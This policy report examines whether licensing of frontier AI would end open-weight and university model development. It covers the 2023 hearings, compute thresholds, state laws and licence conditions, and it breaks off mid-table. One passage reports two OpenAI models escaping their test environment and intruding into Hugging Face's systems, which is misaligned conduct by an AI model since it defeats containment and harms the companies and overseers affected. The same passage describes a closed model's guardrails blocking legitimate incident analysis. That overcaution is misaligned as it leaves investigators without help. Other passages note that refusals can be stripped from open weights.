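# Whether frontier AI licensing would foreclose open-weight and academic model development

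## Licensing, open weights and the foreclosure claim

Frontier AI licensing would require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the idea to the US Senate in 2023. Open-source developers and some academics soon objected that a licensing law would end the publication of powerful models for anyone to download, shut universities out of building them, and leave the technology to a few companies that keep their models private. This objection, the foreclosure claim, has three versions that require different evidence: that the law would make open release illegal, that no open developer could satisfy the law, or only that compliance would cost too much.

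### Weights, and what publishing them changes

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they "determine how the model interprets input data and generates outputs" (Brookings, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer, or train it further on new data (fine-tuning) to make a derivative model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of producing the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and notes that using a finished model is vastly cheaper, so many more people can afford to misuse one than to build one.

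A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor how customers use the model, cut some of them off and repair safeguards that fail. It gives up most of this control when it publishes the weights. Outsiders can remove a published model's trained refusals, "sometimes with trivial ease", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), and the developer may be unable to withdraw the model if a dangerous ability is discovered later. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma also point out in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that a developer cannot patch the copies other people already hold.

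In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and documentation for rebuilding it stayed public.

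Users of open weights value this independence. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. Brookings describes a case from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's closed model Claude, but its guardrails blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack like launching one. The investigators then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help work out what had happened.

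A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service or approved hosts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open-source model" is a stricter term, which requires the developer also to release enough code and information about the training data, and grant enough legal rights, for others to study, modify and rebuild the model. Few people in the licensing dispute distinguish open-weight from open-source models. Anderljung and colleagues use "open-source" for any model released free online, even under a licence that restricts use, and critics who warn about the fate of "open source AI" usually mean open-weight models too.

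Nobel and colleagues object to dividing models into open and closed, since a developer can also share or withhold the training data, code or operating records, each to a different degree. They worry that an all-or-nothing picture of openness makes an outright ban look like an ordinary policy option. For licensing, though, the weights matter most, because outsiders need them to run the model and nobody can take them back once they are released.

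### Licensing and the lighter instruments

A licensing regime makes it unlawful to train or release a covered model without prior permission. Governments also have several less restrictive tools, which both sides of the dispute tend to conflate with licensing.

| Instrument | What it asks of the developer | Can the government stop a release in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or release | Yes, by refusing the licence |
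| Registration | Tell the government who is building what | No |
| Mandatory testing | Test the model for specified dangers | Only if the law makes passing a condition of release |
| Transparency duties | Publish or report information about the model and its risks | No |
| Voluntary review | Let government examiners see the model before release, if the developer agrees | No |

A law's name is a poor guide to its effect. A law that requires models to pass a test works like a licensing law, and a licence that officials grant to everyone who fills in the form is close to registration.

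The effect of a licence also depends on whether it covers deployment or development, a distinction drawn by Anderljung and colleagues. They compare a licence to deploy a model widely to the approval a drug needs before sale. Their closest precedent for a licence to develop one is the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. A university that trained a large model purely for study and never released it would not need a deployment licence, but it would need a development licence before it started training if the model exceeded the coverage threshold. This threshold is the level of compute, cost, revenue or capability above which the rules apply.

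### The dispute of 2023

Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The agency could also revoke licences. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping, and independent auditors would check the results. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted a safety review modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though when pressed she agreed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence.

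Altman did address open models, telling Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop open-source developers, start-ups or researchers working at a smaller scale. He suggested drawing the line by compute or, better, by capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had future systems in mind for licensing, not the models of the time. This concession is real but limited, because it protects open developers only while their models stay below that line. An open developer whose model crossed it would need the same licence as OpenAI, and Altman did not explain how such a developer could get one.

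Marcus's own example strengthens the worry, because he wanted an outside agency to vet Auto-GPT, open-source software that people outside OpenAI had built on its tools.

*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 listed authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim in it. The paper's case for regulating frontier models rests on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting or noticing them. Safeguards on a deployed model do not reliably hold against determined users. And abilities spread quickly, through theft, imitation or open release. Together, these difficulties make a serious argument for checking models before release. A regulator who can only punish violations afterwards can do little once a dangerous model's weights are public, and, as Anderljung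 and colleagues point out, people may discover only after a model's release that it was worth containing.

They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. They also warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose excessive burdens. They called open-sourcing potentially "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets academics study larger models than they otherwise could. For frontier models, however, they thought it might be prudent to keep potentially dangerous capabilities out of open release "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible", much as security researchers wait to disclose a software flaw until the vendor has a fix.

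Jeremy Howard had given feedback on the paper, and his reply on the website fast.ai, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), began as a critical review of it. He argues that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. In his view, the only way to guarantee safety is therefore to deny people the model itself and let them use it through a narrow, supervised service. He concludes that the paper's safety guarantees are "incompatible with open source frontier models". An open model built exactly like an approved closed one would still fail, because anyone could retrain it. Under such guarantees, only a few companies and whoever managed to steal the full model would have it. Howard would regulate the uses of AI, not its development.

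Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, put more weight on motive. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a Senate forum that large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain rules, including licensing, that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. In his autumn 2023 letter *Keep Open Source Free!*, he described spending much of the year persuading governments not to "outlaw, or make impractical, open-sourcing of advanced AI technology". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the firms it covers, in a post of 29 October 2023 reproduced by DailyAI. He warned that if open-source AI were "regulated out of existence", a few American and Chinese companies would control what everyone reads and sees.

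Ng and LeCun also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures. The statement never mentions licensing, though people sometimes treat it as a petition against it. Its signatories warned that a rush to "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power, and they acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should release open models.

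The charge of self-interest has some merit. Fortune (2023) reported an argument from OpenAI's side that open-sourcing extremely powerful AI is unwise, and an admission that competition was, for the moment, a more salient reason for secrecy than safety. But Meta had its own commercial stake in open models, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* objected at the time that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that some of the big companies' challengers were also asking for government intervention.

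By May 2025, Altman was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) called worlds away from his earlier appearance. That August, OpenAI released its own open-weight model. The foreclosure claim has outlasted the proposal that prompted it. Nobel and colleagues wrote in 2026 of licensing and certification schemes that "would, in practice, foreclose open release of some frontier models altogether". This claim is much narrower than LeCun's and easier to defend.

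### Four claims in one

The foreclosure claim contains four propositions, and a given law could make some of them true and others false:

1. The law would forbid open release.
2. Open developers could not meet the law's conditions.
3. The law would catch universities, or cut them off from the models they study.
4. Only closed incumbents would remain.

Whether a licensing law forbids open release depends on its text, and the fear that one might has some basis. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing regime partly so that government could declare that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". AI Frontiers cites bipartisan proposals in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. Even that wording permits some open releases, and prohibiting the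 publication of dangerous frontier models is far from banning open-weight AI.

A law that never mentions open weights could still set a requirement that no open developer can meet. This is what Ng means by "make impractical", and Howard argues for it. His reasoning is sound if a licence requires proof that nobody can misuse the model, or continuing control over every copy. It is much weaker if the licence requires only that the model pose an acceptable risk on release. Regulators approve drugs and aircraft without a guarantee that they will never hurt anyone, and the standards that Anderljung and colleagues sketch range from unrestricted release to no release, depending on the result of a risk assessment. An open model might pass if it turned out to add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Whether the second proposition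 holds therefore depends on the licence conditions that legislators write.

Tests, reports and lawyers make a release more expensive, but not impossible, and Ng's complaints about "burdensome" reporting concern this added expense. The distinction is less clear for small organisations, since a cost that a large company would hardly notice can end a university project.

Licensing could harm university research in two ways. A law might require universities to hold a licence as developers, which would matter only if they train models above the threshold. Or it might not cover universities but cut off the supply of open models that companies now publish and academics study. Writers who fear for research seldom say which they mean. Jeffries, for example, warns in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* of people who want to "make it impossible to do open research" and to share weights and data.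 The second kind of harm seems more plausible on its face, and licensing advocates' remark about how open models help academic research supports it. The government subsidies they suggest for smaller organisations' compliance costs would help only with the first.

The prediction that only closed incumbents would survive is the most ambitious of the four, because it concerns a whole market. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and want its designers to work against this. But judging the prediction also requires a comparison with what would happen without licensing. Frontier models take immense capital to build, and AI Frontiers, while opposing restrictions, acknowledges that a few well-funded firms may end up as the only ones able to develop them. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model weaker than its own closed GPT-5, and Meta was delaying its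 largest open model and hinting that it might keep future ones closed. The United States had no licensing law in force, so licensing does not explain those decisions. Open developers were still close behind, though. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Licensing would do the damage its critics predict if it removed developers who would otherwise have kept up.

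## Which models and developers a threshold would catch

Much of the dispute depends on the coverage threshold, because a university that trains only models below it needs no licence, however hard a licence is to get. Legislators usually base the threshold on training compute, partly because developers can estimate it before training begins, and they often add a second test.

### Estimating training compute

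Laws express compute as a total number of arithmetic operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. For a language model, a standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about four more.

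D counts a token every time the model trains on it. Many recent open models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so N is their active parameter count rather than their total. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and processed 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same sum for other open models gives these results:

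| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | C (FLOP) | Over 10^23? | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? (share reached) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | EleutherAI (nonprofit) | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 | No | No | No (0.02%) |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI (nonprofit) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No (1.2%) |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No (6.3%) |
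| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No (3.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No (3.3%) |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No (4.8%) |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No (6.8%) |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No (18%) |
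| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No (38%) |

Meta also reports 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the approximation works well for that model. It probably underestimates compute for the newer models, whose developers rely more on reinforcement learning. But to bring GLM-5's total to 10^26, Z.ai would have had to use more than 13 times as much compute in later training as in the main training run.

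Whether a licensing law would have covered the university models among these nine depends on its threshold. The European Union attaches duties to models at 10^23 and 10^25, and three American states use 10^26. A law set at 10^26 would have covered none of the nine models. At 10^25 it would have covered two, both from very large companies. At 10^23 it would have covered every model except Pythia, including the main university and nonprofit models that outsiders can study at every stage, starting with the training data.

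Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3 rivalled leading closed models when it came out in December 2024, but Apertus, which came out nine months later and used nearly twice as much compute, did not.

### Three state laws and one number

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that start from the same figure. These laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and none requires a licence. They matter to the licensing dispute because legislators could attach a licence requirement to the definitions already in these laws.

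California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foundation models, which have broad training data, general-purpose outputs and many possible uses. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

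The requirements for the two tiers are very different. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. An ordinary model card, the document developers already post to describe a model, can meet this requirement. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must do all this and also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model.

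In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue floor to the bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the version the governor signed in December 2025. The amended Act has California's compute and revenue tests. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models, and it also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides research computing in the state.

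This exemption addresses part of the foreclosure claim, but it is narrow. It excludes universities in other states and countries, so the Swiss institutions behind Apertus would not qualify if they trained a model large enough to be covered. It also excludes nonprofits that are not universities, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute. The words "to the extent" leave room for dispute over whether a university remains exempt once companies put its published weights into products. Because the Act's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, volunteers who pooled their computers for one large training run could count as a single developer.

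Illinois uses the same two tests in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law keeps the 10^26 definition. The engrossed text has no university exemption, but a developer that shares a frontier model with outsiders mainly so they can research it has not "deployed" it, and so does not have to produce a deployment report. The equivalent carve-out in California and New York covers only developing and evaluating the model.

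New York and Illinois come closest to licensing, through a requirement that California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts. Neither text lets officials refuse a developer who files properly and pays, so this is registration rather than licensing. A later legislature could turn it into a licence by adding one condition.

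The revenue test protects start-ups much better than it protects universities. A big research university takes in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and often a hospital, and the statutes do not limit "gross revenues" to revenue from AI. If such a university in California or Illinois trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it could fall in the same tier as Google. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no sales would stay in the lighter tier.

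Developers cannot easily avoid these laws by moving. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use. For open-weight models, that includes practically every developer above the threshold.

### Models built from other models

Most people who work with open weights fine-tune a model someone else trained rather than training a large one from scratch. If the compute used to train the original model counts toward their total, a threshold that seems far above what they use themselves could catch thousands of small developers.

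In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that SB 53 seems to count a base model's training compute when another company fine-tunes it. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's open Qwen models and has more than enough revenue for the upper tier, so it might technically become a large frontier developer if it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service. He adds that neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute. If the base model's compute did not count, however, companies such as the coding-tool maker Cursor could offer near-frontier models with little oversight.

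The statute's wording gives Airbnb a good defence, though the worry is reasonable. A frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute to train the model, and a company that fine-tunes Qwen has itself used only a tiny fraction of that amount. New York's law has the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that the New York law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models, though fine-tuning is a harder case. The missing disclosure also matters less than Curl suggests, at least for models whose size and token count are public. By the 6ND estimate, training Qwen3-235B took about 5 per cent of the threshold compute, and no plausible amount of customer-service fine-tuning would make up the difference.

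The danger is small for now but would become serious if an open model crossed 10^26 operations. A licensing law that copied the present definition should specify whether the original developer's compute counts toward a fine-tuner's total. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

Distillation is harder to handle because a small "student" model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" can come close to the teacher's ability with far less compute. Curl suggests that regulators may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. This would close a gap for companies that train a large private model and release only its student, but it could also catch very small projects. If the teacher's compute were always added to the student's, a project as cheap as Stanford's Alpaca would count as frontier development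 whenever its teacher was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered a distilled model only if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed that clause, and the current definition does not mention distillation.

### Whether the line will stay where it is

Critics of licensing can accept the arithmetic above and still object that it applies only to current models. Universities now train models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but that may change in the next decade.

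If computing prices keep falling, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that only the largest developers can reach now could be within a university consortium's means in the 2030s. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The main run for Apertus would cost about $9 million on the same assumptions. If the price of computing halved every two years, a project with a $9 million computing budget could reach 10^26 FLOP after eight years. The halving time is a guess, and salaries, failed runs and experiments would add to the cost.

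Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so a threshold fixed at that level would no longer catch only a few models. The projection doesn't count developers, and a few companies that each release many models could account for most of the total.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but points out that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but took less compute to train. After four doublings, or a little over five years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP with a sixteenth of the compute, about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about what Apertus used.

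A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, while missing efficient models with the abilities that worried legislators. A regulator can correct the first error by raising the threshold and the second by lowering it, but can't do both at once. The choice matters a great deal to open developers. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would exempt universities from licensing indefinitely. Lowering it to track a fixed level of danger would eventually cover them, but by then their models would have the abilities of today's frontier systems, and the argument for checking them would be at its strongest.

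California's law favours raising the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this review as the law's response to scope creep. The department must consider comments from academics and the open-source community, and it took public input until June 2026.

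Under SB 53, a regulator cannot change the threshold by itself. An earlier draft would have let a regulator adjust the definition, but amendments replaced that power with recommendations to the Legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have had an agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation. New York's regulator may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting requirements, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, and the rulemaking section gives no express power to alter it. The fear that an official could quietly extend these laws to universities is therefore weak at present, though it would be much stronger against a licensing law with an adjustable threshold.

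Legislatures can still widen coverage openly, and California may do so. SB 53 states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations that include "baseline standards for all AI developers" and independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not define "all", which, read literally, would include a university lab however little compute it used. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California has yet to make in implementing SB 53.

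Some drafters in Congress have distinguished between developers by size. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would keep the 10^26 compute threshold but exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the lighter duties. The later FRONTIER Act has a separate tier for "very large" developers.

### Cost, revenue and capability as alternatives

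A dollar threshold adjusts automatically as computing gets cheaper. If a law covers only training runs that cost more than $100 million, a small developer can use more compute without a licence as prices fall. Partly for this reason, SB 1047 paired a $100 million threshold with one of 10^26 operations. But a cost threshold makes the efficiency problem worse, because it exempts any model that is cheap to train, however dangerous, and it invites disputes about accounting. Apertus was trained on a public supercomputer, and its cost depends on whether you count the market price of the machine time, the electricity, or what the universities paid.

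Revenue is easier to verify, but it describes the developer rather than the model. It works reasonably well as a second test, to decide who can bear a heavy burden. Used alone, it would cover a profitable company that trains nothing dangerous and miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tries to cover such laboratories with criteria such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, or more than 500 AI employees. To be covered, companies would also have to control systems above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

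Altman prefers a capability threshold, and capability is what legislators care about. A capability test could catch a cheap or distilled model that a compute test misses. Its main defect is that nobody can be certain what a model will be able to do before training it, so under a pure capability threshold a university could not know whether it needs a licence to begin. California's review criteria count against a capability threshold for this reason. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider how far a developer can know in advance whether the law applies, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does better on the first two criteria, but outsiders can verify it only when developers publish their figures.

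A threshold based on dangerous abilities also burdens developers who turn out to be exempt. Somebody has to test a model to establish that it lacks such an ability, so if the law has no other threshold, every university and hobbyist who trains a model needs at least some evidence that it falls below the line. Legislators can avoid this by requiring tests only for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Small developers then know before they start whether their model will need testing, but the state accepts that a dangerous model below the compute threshold will reach the public untested.

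## Licence conditions that a released model may be unable to meet

A developer above the threshold has to meet the conditions of its licence. Before release, open and closed developers are about equally able to do so, because each still holds the only copies of its weights. After release, a closed developer can still meet a condition that assumes control over the model, but an open developer cannot, because others have copies of its weights.

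Five federal proposals from 2023 to 2025 show what these conditions might be. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a licensing law for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" in a framework published by Blumenthal's office. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, announced a complete model bill with permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers (*Release*, 2024). The same month, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed tiered licences for models above 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024). In December they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence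 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require testing rather than a licence.

| Condition | Where it appears | When an open-weight developer can meet it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | All five texts | Before release | Cost only |
| Securing weights against theft | Model bill, Romney framework and bill | Until release | Wording, except in the model bill |
| Identifying customers | Model bill; Romney framework, for riskier models | At the first download only | Publication |
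| Monitoring users | Model bill | Never, for copies that others run | Publication |
| Withdrawing or shutting down the model | Model bill | Never, for copies that others hold | Publication |
| Reporting incidents | 2023 framework, model bill | After release, for incidents it hears about | Publication, in part |
| Correcting the model after an incident | No text expressly | Never, for copies that others hold | Publication |
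| Showing that safeguards hold | Model bill, Romney framework and bill | Before release, depending on the test | Both |

### What a developer can do before release

Testing is the easiest condition to meet, because open-weight developers can run evaluations or give examiners their models just as closed developers can. An AI Frontiers article that opposes licensing would still accept a rule requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing.

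The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill is slightly stricter. A developer must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data, weights and other materials on request. It may not deploy the model unless it complies, and "deploy" expressly includes releasing an open-source system. But the bill sets no pass mark, so officials could not stop a developer that cooperated fully from publishing a model that had failed every test. The main risk for open developers is delay, since the department has no deadline for finishing its tests and might treat a developer's participation as incomplete until the tests were done.

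Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about security regulation, calls this a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. The text lends this prediction some support, since it gives the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, though Congress would still have to enact that system.

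An open developer can meet a duty to secure model weights only if the duty ends at release, because nobody can safeguard a file that is posted for the world to download. The Romney bill requires developers to follow standards that federal cybersecurity agencies set "to safeguard artificial intelligence model weights", without stating that the duty ends at release. But the bill's definition of deployment includes open-source release, which would be pointless if the standards prohibited every such release. The Romney framework is clearer, because its standards are meant to ensure that models "are not leaked prematurely or stolen". An open developer can and should keep its weights secure until officials have finished their review, since a theft would make the review useless. One sentence ending the duty at a lawful release would remove the conflict.

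The same fix would not work for the Center for AI Policy's model bill. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the bill requires separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment once a model counts as "high-concern". An applicant for a weights permit earns credit for knowing its customers' real identities, preventing theft and limiting access to other permit holders. Publishing the weights gives everyone access, so the conflict comes from the permit's design rather than loose wording.

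### Conditions that need continuing control

An open developer can ask people to identify themselves before they download a model, but the LLaMA leak showed that a sign-up form identifies only the first recipients. The Romney framework would reserve its customer checks for riskier models, which it suggests licensing for "vetted customers or limited public use". No developer could publish a model's weights under such a licence. The Romney bill also contains know-your-customer rules, but these apply to chip sellers and cloud companies dealing with foreigners, not to people who release models.

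Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers monitor and respond to new information about a model's capabilities and uses after deployment. An open developer can do much of this by following published research, bug reports and the derivatives that people share, but it cannot see what someone does with a private copy. The model bill would require monitoring that covers private copies too, since according to Mowshowitz its deployment criteria include plans to trace the system, monitor it and shut it down if necessary. Each deployment permit also covers a particular set of users, and the developer must reapply if that set changes substantially, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can use it.

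Another of the model bill's criteria is a plan to prevent use in places without adequate AI safety laws. The 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework has a similar provision outside its licensing section. Its licence conditions are risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, which an open developer could probably meet. But the senators also wanted export controls and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. People in those countries can download anything on a public website, so if Congress applied such controls to published weights, it would end open release of the covered models.

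A developer can respond to a shutdown order by closing its service and taking down its download page, but copies on other people's machines keep working. Legislators can avoid demanding the impossible by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, a compromise that also came up in the debate over California's SB 1047, but people could then keep running the other copies. A developer also can't correct copies it doesn't control, though none of the five texts expressly requires it to correct every copy. The 2023 framework requires incident reporting, which an open developer can do for the incidents it learns about. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the 2025 bill has no standing system for reporting incidents.

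Some of this difficulty comes from treating publishing a model and running it as the same act. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an article on SB 1047 from the research lab Answer.AI, separates "release" (making weights and code available) from "deployment" (running a system that uses them). If a law followed this distinction, the company hosting an open model for paying customers, rather than the original developer, would have to identify and monitor those customers. Both Senate bills instead define "deploy" to include open release. Moving the duties to hosts would make the law workable for open developers, but it would do nothing about malicious users who run the model at home, who are the main reason for the monitoring.

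### Proving that safeguards hold

Under the Romney bill, a developer would run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Department of Commerce and submit the results. The office would have up to 90 days to review whether the developer had done enough to stop the model producing outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It could prohibit deployment if it judged these risks "insufficiently mitigated". The developer could ask for another review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Going through every stage, with the maximum wait at each, would take about nine months.

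The bill does not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to end before deploying a model. It forbids deploying a model that the office has prohibited, and it lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, a developer might notify the office and publish the weights the same day. The office could still order a closed service to stop, but a prohibition would come too late for weights that people had already copied.

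The bill lets the office choose whether to test a model as released or after someone has tried to retrain it, and whether an open model could pass depends on that choice. If the office tests the model as released, an open model that refuses dangerous requests does as well as a closed one. But officials would learn little about the danger from this test, because people can sometimes strip an open model's safety controls in minutes, as Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* acknowledges. If the office tests the model after attempted retraining, an open model must either have safeguards that survive retraining or lack the dangerous ability in the first place. An open developer can build a model that lacks the ability, for example by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, though the model may lose some useful knowledge too.

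One provision in the bill helps open developers by limiting the required standards for red-teaming, or adversarial testing, to ways of reducing risk during a model's development and training. The office therefore could not use those standards to demand that developers monitor users after release.

The wording of the standard also matters. The model bill's criteria include a plan to prevent later changes, such as fine-tuning, from making the system more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* would instead make developers legally responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" to prevent harmful retraining of open models. A developer can meet that duty even if someone later defeats its measures.

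### Penalties, exemptions and people who download

| Proposal | Can officials stop a release? | Heaviest penalties | Exemptions or fast track | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes, by refusing a licence | Not specified | None | The senators' 2025 bill dropped the licence |
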